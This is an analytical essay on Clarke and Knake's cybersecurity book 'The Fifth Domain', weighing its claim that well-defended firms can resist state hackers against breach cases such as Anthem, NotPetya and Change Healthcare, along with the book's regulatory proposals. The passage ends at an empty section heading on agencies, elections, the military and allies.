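# "The Fifth Domain" (2019) by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake: the argument that cyber defense can win

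## The book, its authors and the belief it disputes

*The Fifth Domain* is a book on cybersecurity by Richard A. Clarke and Robert K. Knake, two former White House officials. Penguin Press published it on 16 July 2019. It mainly argues that well-run companies can now withstand attacks even by government hacking units, and that the rest of the United States could do the same if its government acted. Ten years earlier, Clarke and Knake had thought it impossible for companies to withstand such attacks.

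The title is a Pentagon term. The American military classifies warfare by domain, or where it happens, and for a long time its domains were land, sea, air and space. Pellerin's *Lynn* (2010) reports that William J. Lynn III, the deputy defense secretary, said in October 2010 that his department was ready to add cyberspace. Clarke and Knake use the term more broadly. In an interview, The CyberWire's *The Fifth Domain coauthor Richard A. Clarke*, Clarke said the book also covers what happens in cyberspace every day to companies and private individuals.

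Clarke and Knake begin with recent attacks and soon turn to companies, discussing whether all of them get hacked, how defenders can interrupt an attack, what technology they use and how they recover. The next chapters, on government, cover regulation, online identity, the shortage of skilled staff, the power grid and the federal agencies' own networks. The book then discusses the military, a proposed internet agreement among like-minded countries, and elections. Three chapters cover new technologies (artificial intelligence, quantum computing, and 5G mobile networks with the devices they connect), and one covers what individuals can do for themselves. The last chapter, "Everything done but the coding", is named after a programmers' saying about projects that have a design but no product yet.

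Clarke advised Presidents Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton on intelligence and counterterrorism, according to the publisher's biographies for Clarke and Knake's *The Fifth Domain*. Clinton made him national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counterterrorism in 1998. He then served George W. Bush as special adviser on cybersecurity, left government in 2003, and by 2019 chaired the security consultancy Good Harbor.

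Knake was director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council under President Obama from 2011 to 2015. When the book came out, he was a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, and an adviser to startups and Fortune 500 companies. He returned to the White House in 2022 as the first deputy national cyber director and led the development of the National Cybersecurity Strategy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rob Knake*. Thompson's review, *The Fifth Domain*, places both men on George W. Bush's National Security Council and credits them jointly with the national strategy of 2003, which fits Clarke's career but not Knake's. Both men have been paid to advise companies, so they have seen corporate defenses in a way few outsiders do, but they also have a reason to believe that good advice works.

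### Offensive preference

Clarke and Knake dispute the belief that cyber conflict has what they call an "offensive preference", meaning that attacking is cheaper or more likely to succeed than defending. They write in *The Fifth Domain*, as quoted by Rowe (2024), that computer scientists and network engineers commonly believe there is "an enormous offensive preference".

An ordinary intrusion shows why. *Revealed*, Dmitri Alperovitch's 2011 white paper for the antivirus company McAfee, describes a typical one. An employee with useful access receives an email carrying code that exploits a vulnerability, or flaw in software. If the company has not installed the patch, which is the software maker's correction for the flaw, the code downloads malware (malicious software) that opens a hidden channel to a server the attackers control. The attackers then work their way from machine to machine and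 copy what they came for. The company has now suffered a breach, meaning that outsiders have got into systems or data it meant to keep closed. Criminals who use ransomware lock the data and demand payment to release it. Baltimore and Atlanta both refused to pay after such attacks and spent millions on repairs, as Mother Jones noted in an interview with Clarke.

The attacker in this story needs one person to open one email on one unpatched machine, while the defender has to keep thinking of every person and every machine.

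In a September 2010 speech, which Garamone reported in *Lynn* (2010), Lynn added that defense took more work than attack. Advanced defensive software ran to between 5 and 10 million lines of code, he said, while the average piece of malware had stayed at about 170 lines for a decade. He also said that defenders would always lag behind in developing countermeasures because the internet had not been designed with security in mind. The threat of retaliation would not deter much, he argued, because investigators might need months or years to identify an attacker, if they could do it at all.

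Line counts are a poor measure of cost. One defensive product protects many customers, and the 170 lines don't reflect the labor of choosing a target, getting in and knowing what to steal. Lynn did not think the imbalance was permanent, and expected new techniques to narrow it over time. Still, he was the Pentagon's second-ranking official when he called cyberwarfare "offense-dominant", and the view was respectable.

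The belief also has consequences outside company budgets. If governments expect a first strike on an enemy's networks to get through, they have a reason to strike early in a crisis, before the other side does. Clarke, who worked on nuclear arms control early in his career, made this point at a conference in May 2019, as recorded in The CyberWire's *Crisis stability in the fifth domain* (2019): "Crisis instability comes when an aggressor thinks it can win." On this reasoning, a credible defense protects its owner and also makes striking first less attractive.

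Clarke and Knake had shared the common view. The central argument of their earlier book, *Cyber War* (2010), was that the United States could wage an offensive cyberwar but had virtually no defense against one, according to Smithsonian's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*. Clarke's assessment of North Korea at the time shows how little he thought defenders could achieve by skill. In Fresh Air's *Richard Clarke On The Growing 'Cyberwar' Threat* (2010), he rated the country's defenses about the best in the world because few lines led into it and computer networks controlled very little there.

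The government's position was that American companies should defend themselves. Clarke called that "a formula that will not work in the face of sophisticated threats", and compared it to telling U.S. Steel in the Second World War to buy its own guns against Nazi bombers. By 2019 he had come close to adopting that position himself. In The Cipher Brief's *Avoiding War in the Fifth Domain*, he said that the government would not and should not defend companies at a detailed level, and that the big banks did a much better job of it themselves. The change makes sense only if he had become convinced that a company can defend itself successfully.

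### From two kinds of company to three

The slogan for the pessimistic view came from Alperovitch's white paper, in which he divided the world's 2,000 largest firms into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know." His evidence came from the logs of a single server, which one group of intruders had used since at least mid-2006. In those logs he identified 72 victims, 49 of them in the United States, including 13 defense contractors. The intruders had been inside one Asian country's Olympic committee, on and off, for 28 months.

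Seventy-two victims of one group are not enough to show that every large company had intruders. Alperovitch based that claim on his experience of other investigations, many of which were never made public. The slogan is also hard to test, because a firm that searches its network and finds nothing falls into the second category. It still became a regular feature of cybersecurity conferences.

Then Alperovitch changed his mind. He told Hackett (2019), in *What Separates the Hacks and the Hack-Nots*, that the two old categories still existed, but that there was now "a third type that's able to successfully defend itself against intrusion." Hackett remarks that one could take this for a sales pitch. CrowdStrike, the security company Alperovitch had co-founded, had gone public the month before. Clarke and Knake adopted the revision anyway, and titled an early chapter of their book "Two kinds of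 companies?"

Descriptions of the third kind of company differ. For Alperovitch, it keeps intruders out. In a Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Inside Quantum Technology's *Today’s ‘Cyber-Resilient’ Firms Gearing Up for Future Cyberattacks from Quantum Tech*, Clarke and Knake describe a firm that suffers little or no damage when hackers get in. Clarke gave The Cipher Brief a definition that covers both, and made a much stronger claim in WhoWhatWhy's *Cyber Armies Are on the March*, where the third kind is the company that "has not been hacked and probably won't be."

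A single successful intrusion refutes the strong version of the claim, but the essay's version holds despite any number of intrusions, as long as the harm stays small.

Clarke's own remarks also weaken the evidence that some companies have avoided breaches. He conceded to The Cipher Brief that some companies with no known breach have had one and won't admit it. He told Mother Jones that corporations spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on security "don't detect Russian GRU attacks" (the GRU is Russia's military intelligence service), so county election officials could not know whether Russia had hacked them. If corporations do miss such attacks, the lack of a known breach at a large one is weak evidence that no spy got in. It is better evidence that the company avoided destructive attacks, which nobody overlooks. The case Clarke cites most often is a destructive attack, the Russian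 malware NotPetya, which wiped companies' computers in 2017 but left some firms unharmed.

### What "defense can win" may mean

Knake set out the thesis in *Building Resilience in the Fifth Domain*, published the same day as the book. Its summary begins, "The time for new cyber strategies is over." Knake argues that the United States has had the right strategy since 1998, when Clarke drafted the presidential directive that made private owners responsible for protecting their own systems, with government in a supporting role. He thinks the country lacked a goal that people could rally to, and he proposes "cyber resilience". In The Cipher Brief, Clarke states the thesis more bluntly and applies it to companies: "cybersecurity today is achievable in an enterprise. It's not hopeless."

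Knake takes his definition of resilience from Judith Rodin, a psychologist who led work on the resilience of American cities as head of the Rockefeller Foundation. She defines it as the capacity to prepare for disruptions, recover from them, and "adapt and grow from a disruptive experience." For computers, this means limiting the harm of an intrusion, recovering quickly and adapting, without assuming that every intrusion can be prevented. Success then depends on what happens after an intrusion rather than on whether one occurs. Prevention still matters, since the Council on Foreign Relations' description of Clarke and Knake's *The Fifth Domain* (2019) includes building systems that can resist most attacks.

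So when someone says that defense can win, at least three different things may be meant, and each needs its own evidence:

- (a) The best-defended firms avoid serious harm, even from state attackers.
- (b) Defending becomes cheap relative to attacking.
- (c) The whole country becomes resilient, including its small firms, county governments and pipelines.

Knake states as fact that some companies "are already resilient," but he uses the future tense for the nation: "we will need innovations that reduce costs and automate security processes." He says we will also need incentives for companies to value their own data enough to protect it. He wants cheap defense and a resilient country, but does not say that anyone has them yet.

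Even the claim about firms is vague, because Clarke and Knake do not agree on how many there are. Knake writes of a "handful", Clarke told Mother Jones that there were "a large number of those companies", and they wrote "many" in their joint essay. A handful would show that success is possible, but not that an ordinary company can expect it.

The success of the best firms does little to support the separate claim about cost. The handful of firms Knake cites are spending millions of dollars and hiring thousands of specialists, as one would expect if attacking were still cheaper than defending. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Fifth Domain*, reports that an attack on a bank costs almost nothing compared with what the bank spends on security. Clarke and Knake use "offensive preference" to cover both the price of an attack and its chance of success. Their resilient companies have reduced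 the chance that an attack on them succeeds, but have paid heavily to do so. Reversing the cost advantage is an aspiration, and Howard (2020), in *Cybersecurity Canon Book Review*, lists among the book's big ideas that attackers should have to spend resources to keep up with defenders, "not the other way around." Clarke and Knake write that the balance between offense and defense is changing, but they add, in a passage that Rowe quotes, that new technology "could shift the balance in either direction".

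Clarke was gloomy about the country as a whole. He told Mother Jones that very little had happened in ten years to protect the power grid, the gas pipelines or the military's own weapons, and "almost nothing" to secure the government. In Aspen Public Radio's *A Look At The Vulnerabilities And Capabilities Of American Cybersecurity* (2019), an NPR interview from the day the book was published, he said that since *Cyber War* he had grown more optimistic about major companies and less optimistic about avoiding a cyberwar. These two outlooks are hard to separate. Clarke told The Cipher Brief that a company can spend the money and defend itself well, and "you're still vulnerable to the whole system collapsing outside of your company." A bank with excellent security still needs electricity, so while the country remains vulnerable, the bank's security protects it only from attacks on its own network.

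## How companies are said to keep attackers from doing harm

Clarke and Knake consider *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 white paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, the greatest advance in cybersecurity of the decade before their book. The paper introduced the kill chain for intrusions, which models an attack as a sequence of steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. In *Preparing for the Future*, Knake (2019) told a House subcommittee that the paper had shown defenders how to take the advantage away from attackers.

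### The kill chain

On the common view, an attacker needs to find one vulnerable machine while the defender has to protect all of them. But getting into one machine is seldom the goal. The attacker wants to copy or destroy something, and has to complete seven steps to do it:

| Step | What the attacker does | One way to notice or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites | Look for odd patterns in visits to the company's website |
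| Weaponization | Hides malware in an ordinary file, such as a PDF | Recognize the attacker's usual way of packing the file |
| Delivery | Sends the file by email, website or USB stick | Filter email and web traffic |
| Exploitation | Runs the code, by using a software flaw or tricking a person | Patch the flaw |
| Installation | Adds a backdoor for getting in again | Run antivirus software |
| Command and control | Steers the infected machine from an outside server | Block the server's address |
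| Actions on objectives | Copies, alters or destroys data, or moves to other machines | Check activity logs and set up decoy machines |

Breaking in is only the fourth of seven steps in an attack, so the defender has three chances to catch the attacker before it and three after. As Knake put it, attackers must avoid detection at every stage, while "defenders only need to detect them at any one stage."

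Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three emails that Lockheed's security team caught in March 2009. The first went to five people and appeared to concern an aerospace conference. Its PDF attachment exploited a flaw that Adobe had acknowledged but did not patch for another week. The analysts recorded the sender, the internet address it came through, the method of scrambling the file and the backdoor inside. A second email arrived the next day through a different address, and the team blocked it because it shared other features with the first.

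The third email, on 23 March, had a new sender and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". It carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker did not yet know about. Microsoft did not patch it until 12 May. But the email came through the same address as the second one and contained the same backdoor, and Lockheed blocked it on delivery.

Defenders can stop an exploit nobody has seen before if the attacker reuses something else. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers have to reuse tools to keep intrusions affordable, which makes their persistence a weakness. They conclude that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage.

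That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Lockheed chose the case, and the attacker in it used an identical backdoor three times in three weeks. A state attacker who wanted one target badly enough could build everything from scratch. That would cost more, but Hutchins and colleagues left measuring attackers' costs to later research. Lockheed also credits the kill chain with stopping a later intrusion connected with the SecurID login system. A company representative said in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* that no information was lost. One of Lockheed's defenses there works at the last step by refusing even logged-in users any information they have no valid reason to see.

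MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has since divided the later part of the chain into much smaller steps. Its catalogue, ATT&CK, lists techniques intruders have used, so that a company can check which ones it would notice. Knake counts 22 steps in it after the first break-in. Thompson, reviewing Clarke and Knake, counts 11 areas and more than 200 tactics.

### One attempt and thirty attempts

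Suppose, for illustration, that a defender has a 30 percent chance of stopping an attacker at each of the kill chain's seven steps, and that the steps are independent. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7^7, or about 8 percent, even though the defender is weak at every step. But state attackers keep trying, and the probability that at least one of thirty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.082)^30, or about 92 percent.

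Lockheed's three emails were not independent in this sense, because the team learned from each one. Such learning helps enormously, but only if the defender improves a lot. Suppose the first failed attempt teaches the defender to stop 60 percent of attempts at each step instead of 30 percent. The attacker's chance of getting through at least once in thirty tries drops from 92 percent to about one in eight, and most of the remaining chance comes from the first try. If the defender improves only to 40 percent, the attacker's chance is still about 60 percent.

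Defenders also learn only from attempts they notice. If a patch defeats an exploit and nobody investigates, the attacker can return with a better one. Hutchins and colleagues therefore want analysts to examine blocked emails as well as successful ones, in case they contain a new exploit or backdoor. Thirty different attackers with thirty sets of tools would raise the odds of a successful attack again, since lessons from one would not help much against the next. This is a reason for companies to share threat information, through bodies such as the Cyber Threat Alliance or the centers that individual industries run, so that they can learn from attacks on one another.

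The multiplication can also make defense look easier than it is. If the attack were divided into ATT&CK's 22 steps instead of seven, the same 30 percent chance of stopping the attacker at each step would cut a single attempt's chance of success to 0.04 percent, although the attack itself would be no harder. Real steps also aren't independent. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password may look like an administrator at every later step, so one failure by the defender leads to several more.

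### Patches, segments and rehearsals

According to Thompson's review of Clarke and Knake, companies that defend themselves well patch consistently, divide their networks into segments, monitor threats constantly and fund this work adequately. Patching removes known flaws, but it would not have stopped any of Lockheed's three emails, because no patch existed yet. Segmentation puts barriers between parts of a network, so an intruder who gets into a sales office's computers cannot move straight on to the customer database.

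Knake points to software that monitors individual computers for unusual behavior and lets staff hunt for intruders across a large company. He argues that defenders should have the advantage once an intruder is inside, provided they know their own network better than the intruder does. He also mentions temporary computing environments, which a company creates for one task and then deletes, removing any access an attacker has gained there. Smaller companies can buy much of this. In The Cipher Brief, Clarke advised them to use a big cloud provider and pay a security firm to manage the rest.

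Companies can also limit harm by preparing to recover from attacks. Clarke told The Cipher Brief that he had gone into big companies that had nice crisis plans but were unprepared because they had never practiced them. His firm's slogan is "never let your first crisis be a real one." He sells crisis exercises, but the advice is sensible, particularly against ransomware and other destructive attacks, where the damage grows with every day of downtime. It helps less against theft, because a company that can restore wiped computers from a backup still can't get stolen medical records back.

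### Governance and money

None of these practices is secret, so Clarke and Knake also ask why some companies follow them and others don't. Clarke told The Cipher Brief that two things seemed to go with success, "whether or not it's cause and effect".

Governance is one part of this defense. Clarke thinks a company's chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for its cybersecurity, should not report to the head of IT. That arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the head of IT has to keep systems running and projects within budget, and security work can interfere with both. He also wants a board member who understands cybersecurity, helps develop the program and asks for regular figures. In PBS's *Richard Clarke Discusses Cyber Security* (2019), he also called for a culture in which employees know why they should put up with some inconvenience.

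The other is money, measured as the share of the IT budget that goes to security. Clarke told The CyberWire that companies spending 3 or 4 percent "get hacked", while those spending 8 to 10 percent "do not get hacked." He was more careful with The Cipher Brief, where he called the percentage "a crude metric", admitted that its definition was a problem, and said a company at 8 to 10 percent was "probably immune to attack". He traces the low figure to the 1990s, when there was little to buy beyond antivirus software, firewalls and intrusion detection. In Corporate Board Member's *Winning The Cyber War*, Clarke said the big banks were running 75 or 80 security products at once by 2019, and getting that many to work together is expensive in itself.

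Even "probably immune" is too strong. Clarke's evidence consists of interviews and his own consulting clients, and a company can raise the share of its IT budget spent on security by cutting the rest of that budget. Hackett's *Should Companies Bolster Their Cybersecurity by 'Hacking Back?'* (2019) also contains a counterexample. Alperovitch described a Fortune 500 hospitality company that spent only $11 million a year on security, yet he was convinced it was among the most secure he had seen. Its chairman had given the CISO his cell phone number and told them to call day or night if anyone said no. The company was Alperovitch's customer, so he is hardly neutral, but the story suggests that authority can partly make up for a smaller budget.

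JPMorgan, the usual example of a big spender, and other major banks each spend more than $500 million a year on protecting themselves, Thompson reports. Yet hackers had earlier stolen personal information on around 80 million JPMorgan customers, though not their social security numbers, according to Fortune (2015). Breaches may also lead to spending. The health insurer Anthem, for example, spent $115 million on security improvements after it was breached.

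The worst problem is knowing which companies "do not get hacked", because most major companies that Russia or China attacks don't notice, as Clarke himself told PBS. This is also a problem for the kill chain, since a defender needs to detect an attacker only once but may not do even that.

### NotPetya

NotPetya avoids this difficulty because companies notice when their computers are wiped. The Russian military released it against companies in Ukraine in 2017, and it spread around the world. Its victims included FedEx, the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk. Clarke put the losses at about $10 billion. He told PBS that containers stopped moving at 70 ports because nobody knew what was in them or where they were going, and that production of cancer drugs stopped.

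According to The CyberWire, Clarke cited the companies that escaped NotPetya as proof of his argument at the conference in May 2019. He told Hackett that Boeing, DowDuPont and Johnson & Johnson had all been doing business in Ukraine and "were the dogs that didn't bark". Thompson's review lists Boeing, Ericsson and Siemens as unharmed. Hackett says the unharmed firms had patched the flaw that NotPetya exploited, which is why they escaped.

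Patching helped, and Microsoft had issued the patch three months earlier. But NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to patched ones, so the patch was not enough once the malware was inside a company's network. It mostly got in through a tampered update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for taxes and accounting. A company in Ukraine with mediocre defenses might have escaped because it used different accounting software, while one that ran M.E.Doc on a machine cut off from the rest of its network would have escaped through good segmentation. Both would appear on Clarke's list. Telling them apart would require comparing companies that ran M.E.Doc and were wiped with companies that ran it and were not, and Hackett's article does not mention the program.

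Even a clean comparison would support only part of the thesis. NotPetya came from a state attacker, but it spread automatically, and Clarke himself calls the damage outside Ukraine collateral. Hutchins and colleagues accepted in 2011 that technology had greatly reduced the risk from self-spreading code. They designed the kill chain for the harder case, in which people choose a target, run the attack by hand and adapt when something fails. Boeing's escape from NotPetya in 2017 is therefore little evidence that it could keep out Russian officers who targeted it.

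### The insurers and the Fortune 500

In Clarke and Knake's second case, unlike the first, the attackers chose their targets. Todd Inskeep and other researchers at the consultancy Booz Allen looked at five years of data on the largest American health insurers. According to the book, Anthem, the second largest, lost some 78 million records in 2015. Aetna, the third largest, lost 12,000 to cyber incidents, and UnitedHealth, the largest, lost none. Of the other seven in the top ten, four reported no losses to cyber theft, and three reported 37,000 lost records out of 28 million. Clarke and Knake use these figures to answer the objection that a blocked attacker will find another way in and eventually win.

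Anthem's figure is solid, since state insurance regulators put it at 78.8 million people in their *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* (2016) with the company. Aetna's is harder to check and depends on what counts as a cyber incident. Aetna reported in 2017 that two web services had displayed members' documents without requiring a login, according to HHS's *Aetna Pays $1,000,000 to Settle Three HIPAA Breaches* (2020). That exposed 5,002 people, and a separate mailing to 11,887 members used window envelopes that showed the words "HIV medication", according to Willkie's *Aetna settles HIPAA breaches with HHS* (2020). Neither incident was a theft by hackers. UnitedHealth's figure of zero is based on what the company reported.

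The choice of ten companies also matters. Two other insurers, Premera and Excellus, reported hacks in 2015 that affected 11 million and 10 million people, as listed in Becker's Hospital Review's *OCR portal*. Based on the book's figures, neither can have been in the top ten.

Even if all the figures are right, they don't show that nine insurers were better defended than Anthem. If all ten had identical defenses and the same 2 percent chance of a huge breach each year (an invented figure), each would have a 90 percent chance (0.98^5) of getting through five years unharmed. The most likely number of huge breaches among the ten would be one, which is what Clarke and Knake found, so luck alone could explain the pattern. The insurers' defenses surely did differ in quality, but these data can't show that the differences mattered.

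The examiners' findings at Anthem make luck a more plausible explanation. According to the *Regulatory Settlement Agreement*, Anthem's defenses before the breach matched or exceeded those of a typical organization of its size and type. The company had a detailed response plan and had rehearsed it several times. The attack began on 18 February 2014, when someone at a subsidiary opened a phishing email. The intruder used at least 50 accounts and 90 systems, and began removing data in December. Anthem noticed the intrusion on 27 January 2015 and shut the intruder out within three days, but the records had already been taken. The examiners concluded, with medium confidence, that the attacker was working for a foreign government.

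Under the kill-chain model, Anthem had more than nine months between the first email and the first theft in which a single detection could have saved the data. State insurance regulators imposed no fine, but the federal health department settled with Anthem for a record $16 million, and the department's director for civil rights said that the company had "failed to implement appropriate measures for detecting hackers", as the law firm Hunton reported. The regulators and the department could both be right if typical defenses for a large insurer in 2014 were not good enough.

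The book's count of the Fortune 500 is weaker evidence because it mostly measures disclosure. Clarke and Knake write that, in their analysis of public information, fewer than half of these companies had reported a significant incident in the previous decade. They acknowledge that the rest had either kept attackers out or "convinced their lawyers" that nothing taken required disclosure. Clarke told PBS that some Washington lawyers would never see a reportable breach "no matter how bad". There is no independent count to compare with the book's.

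### Change Healthcare

UnitedHealth had the cleanest record in the insurer comparison until February 2024, when criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth unit that handles claims and payments for much of the American health system. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress in May that the attackers had used stolen login details on 12 February to enter a portal for remote access. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The attackers moved through Change's systems, copied data and set off ransomware nine days later.

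Witty decided to pay the ransom, $22 million in bitcoin. He testified that the attack had not spread to the rest of UnitedHealth, which had cut its connections to Change. Cutting them contained the malware but also left hospitals and pharmacies across the country unable to process claims. In July 2025 Change told the US health department that the breach had affected about 192.7 million people, more than twice as many as the Anthem breach.

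UnitedHealth had bought Change in October 2022, and Witty said it was still upgrading the unit's older technology. The attack is therefore poor evidence about the defenses that Clarke and Knake praised in 2019. It does show that a clean five-year record gives little assurance about a company that keeps buying others. UnitedHealth had owned Change for 16 months when the attack came, and the attackers were criminals rather than a state. The industry also knew about the gap they used, since Anthem had added two-factor authentication to all its remote access after its own breach in 2015.

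## What the book asks government to do

Clarke and Knake want companies to defend their own systems and the government to do the jobs that companies can't. At the conference in May 2019, Clarke said these jobs included regulation, research and diplomacy, according to The CyberWire. Knake later stressed intelligence, saying in April 2022, when he was working at the White House, "Only the U.S. government can collect intelligence" (UPI, 2022). That is an overstatement, although companies do lack spies in foreign ministries. Lostri and Pell (2023) point out in *The Biden-Harris Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy* that the government has itself acknowledged that companies often have a broader and more detailed view of attackers than it does.

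The book makes about 80 recommendations, and Clarke told The Cipher Brief that most of them concern public policy. Even well-defended companies need these policies because they depend on the power grid. Clarke said most American electricity generation had moved to gas-fired plants, which get their gas from a very few major pipelines. The director of national intelligence had warned that China could disrupt the pipeline system. An attack on one badly defended pipeline company could therefore shut down many well-defended customers.

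### The war scenario

Clarke and Knake also warn in the book that a cyberattack is likely to provoke America's next major war. Clarke described two ways this could happen. The victim of a painful cyberattack could retaliate with bombs, as the Pentagon reserves the right to do, or an aggressor could use a cyberattack to disable an enemy's defenses just before invading.

The book includes a fictional scenario in which Iran and Israel start fighting and the president orders the military to resupply Israel, as Nixon did in 1973. The supplies never leave because trains derail, malware wipes the computers at ports, and the power fails at the bases and factories the operation needs. This is a good argument for protecting ports and railways, but it doesn't show a cyberattack causing a war, since the war has already begun when the attack blocks American help.

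Clarke's real examples are mixed. Israel had recently bombed a Hamas cyber headquarters in response to cyberattacks, but Israel and Hamas were already in conflict. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump chose a cyberattack instead of a conventional strike. Clarke worried that leaders would come to see such attacks as harmless and set off something worse.

He doesn't think the threat of retaliation is enough protection. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he described a winter blackout in which food has run out and the president announces on the radio that America has just done the same to Moscow, which would not restore power at home.

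### Outcome-based regulation

Knake told a House subcommittee in October 2019 that governments had spent most of the past twenty years hoping markets would solve the problem of cybersecurity, and that markets alone would not do so. If a pipeline shuts down, for example, its owner loses revenue, but the factories and hospitals that lose power suffer most of the harm, so the owner has too little reason to prevent a shutdown.

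Howard lists outcome-based regulation among the book's big ideas. Such rules require a company to achieve a result, or make it bear the cost of failure, but let it choose the method. Clarke gave Knowledge at Wharton an example of what can happen when a regulator controls the details instead. For years the Food and Drug Administration said nobody could change a medical device once it was certified, so many devices kept running unpatched copies of Windows 98. The agency has since said that connected devices must be securable.

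The book suggests that companies post bonds to cover the loss of personal data. Knake told the subcommittee about a similar scheme he was developing with Stephen Flynn of Northeastern University. It copies the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The Act requires ships entering American waters to prove that their owners or insurers can pay to clean up a spill. Under Knake and Flynn's scheme, Congress would set a dollar figure for each personal record, and anyone holding such records would have to insure them for the full amount. Insurers would charge badly defended companies more.

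Suppose Congress chose $100 a record (an invented figure). Anthem, with its 78.8 million records, would have needed $7.9 billion of insurance. If the insurer put the chance of losing them all at 2 percent a year, the premium would be at least $158 million a year, and halving the risk would save Anthem about $79 million of that. At the same odds, halving the risk of paying its $16 million federal settlement would save an expected $160,000 a year. Anthem had other costs from its breach, but the saving on insurance would still be far larger. The scheme would also encourage companies to delete records they no longer need.

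The comparison with oil has an important flaw, because a data breach can go unnoticed more easily than an oil spill, and a charge of $100 a record would give companies more reason not to look for breaches. Insurers would also struggle to tell well-defended companies from lucky ones, and might resort to checklists of their own. Knake conceded that existing cyber insurance was merely transferring risk and enriching criminals.

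He thought the model could work for natural gas pipelines too, with owners insuring against the cost of a disruption. That version looks more promising, because nobody can hide a pipeline shutdown. The losses might be too large for private insurers, though.

The book's other example, according to Howard, is a fine for companies that pay ransoms. A company hit by ransomware compares the ransom with the cost of doing without its data. It has no reason to count the harm to victims of later attacks that the ransom helps fund. A fine makes paying more expensive, which makes good backups more valuable. *Uneasy case for a ransom tax* makes a similar argument for a tax, which could encourage better security before an attack and, if companies are sensitive enough to the price, reduce payments.

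Fining companies for paying ransoms may not work well. A fine equal to the ransom would hardly have changed UnitedHealth's decision to pay after the Change Healthcare attack, and one large enough to change it might have prolonged the disruption for patients. The Atlantic Council's *What to do about ransomware payments* raises related objections to a ban on payments: it would punish victims, divert officials from pursuing the criminals, and probably not stop the payments. A fine also fits poorly with outcome-based regulation, because a company with terrible defenses owes nothing if it refuses to pay the ransom.

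Clarke and Knake propose compulsory bonds and fines, and Thompson writes in his review that they endorse an overhauled regulatory regime. Baksh (2019) reports in *Former White House official Clarke outlines rules, structural changes* that Clarke also called for the Department of Homeland Security to have a regulatory role. Thompson still says Clarke and Knake want government only to "nudge", suggest and share information. "Nudge" may describe how they would treat most companies, but it is too weak a word for their plans for critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, such as power grids, pipelines, hospitals and banks.

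### Whether mandates help

Thompson reports that earlier federal attempts at regulation failed because of fears that "regulation is anathema to innovation." Clarke and Knake reply with examples of targeted rules that spurred innovation, and add that states are regulating anyway. Knake told the subcommittee that the industries that manage cyber risk best, finance and defense, are actively regulated and pioneered many of the methods that now work.

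This is suggestive, but banks and weapons makers also have more money and more determined enemies than most companies. Health insurers had to follow federal security rules too, and hackers still stole Anthem's records.

The best evidence against mandates comes from a national cyber director who supported them. In a November 2024 speech (White House, 2024), the director said that security chiefs in one industry had reported spending 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance. Much of that time went to duplicate requirements, which can weaken security by taking people away from defense. A single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). Clarke complained of the same problem in 2019 and wanted one light-touch set of rules instead of 20 federal sets plus state rules.

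The director argued for mandates because a company that invests in security may lose customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't. The public also gets more value from a water or power company than its shareholders do, so the company will never find it profitable to prevent all the harm its failure would cause. A mandate can require the protection that isn't profitable, and because it also applies to rivals, it stops companies from competing to spend less on security.

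The complaints about paperwork are mostly about badly written and overlapping rules, so they would refute this argument in practice only if governments couldn't write better ones. Daniels (2023), in *How to Bake Cybersecurity Regulations*, warns that governments could easily do more harm than good. He recommends simple rules that vary with a company's industry, size and importance, and that don't treat every breach as a violation. Outcome-based rules avoid some of the box-ticking, but a strict charge for every lost record comes close to the zero tolerance he warns against.

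### The power grid

In Howard's summary, *The Fifth Domain* holds that the American power grid "is owned", meaning that intruders already control parts of it. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that disrupting the grid with an attack would still be extremely difficult and would take months of planning and a wide range of experts. That makes states the main threat. Russian hackers disrupted Ukraine's grid in 2015 and again in 2016.

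In the short term, Clarke and Knake want to bring in the best commercial incident-response teams to find and remove intruders. This can take a long time. Howard's timeline includes an Iranian intrusion into a US Navy network that resisted removal efforts for more than two years. A state attacker can also come back, and the teams would then have to return.

In the long term, Clarke and Knake want to replace the centralized power grid with what Thompson calls a "segmented, diverse-sourced microgrid" architecture. A microgrid is a small local grid that can disconnect from the rest and run on its own power sources. This is like dividing a company's network into segments. An attacker trying to black out a region would have to break into many small grids, and a town with solar panels and batteries would keep some power if its gas supply stopped.

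More small power sources also give attackers more places to get in, a danger Kern (2019) discusses in *US Power Grid Attack Points Surge With Proliferating DERs*. Whether the plan helps depends on how much the microgrids differ. If a thousand of them ran the same internet-connected controller, one flaw in it could expose them all. Clarke acknowledged that designing security into a new grid is much easier than adding it to a 100-year-old one.

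The grid already had mandatory federal security standards, which casts doubt on the idea that mandates are enough. In *As Russians hack the US grid, a look at what's needed* (The Conversation, 2018), researchers considered the standards sufficient against the threats seen so far, but said it was hard to make sure everyone followed them. Clarke wanted stronger standards, according to *Expert warns of cyber attacks on power grid* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019). If the researchers were right, enforcing the existing standards would have done more good than strengthening them.

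### Agencies, elections, the military and allies

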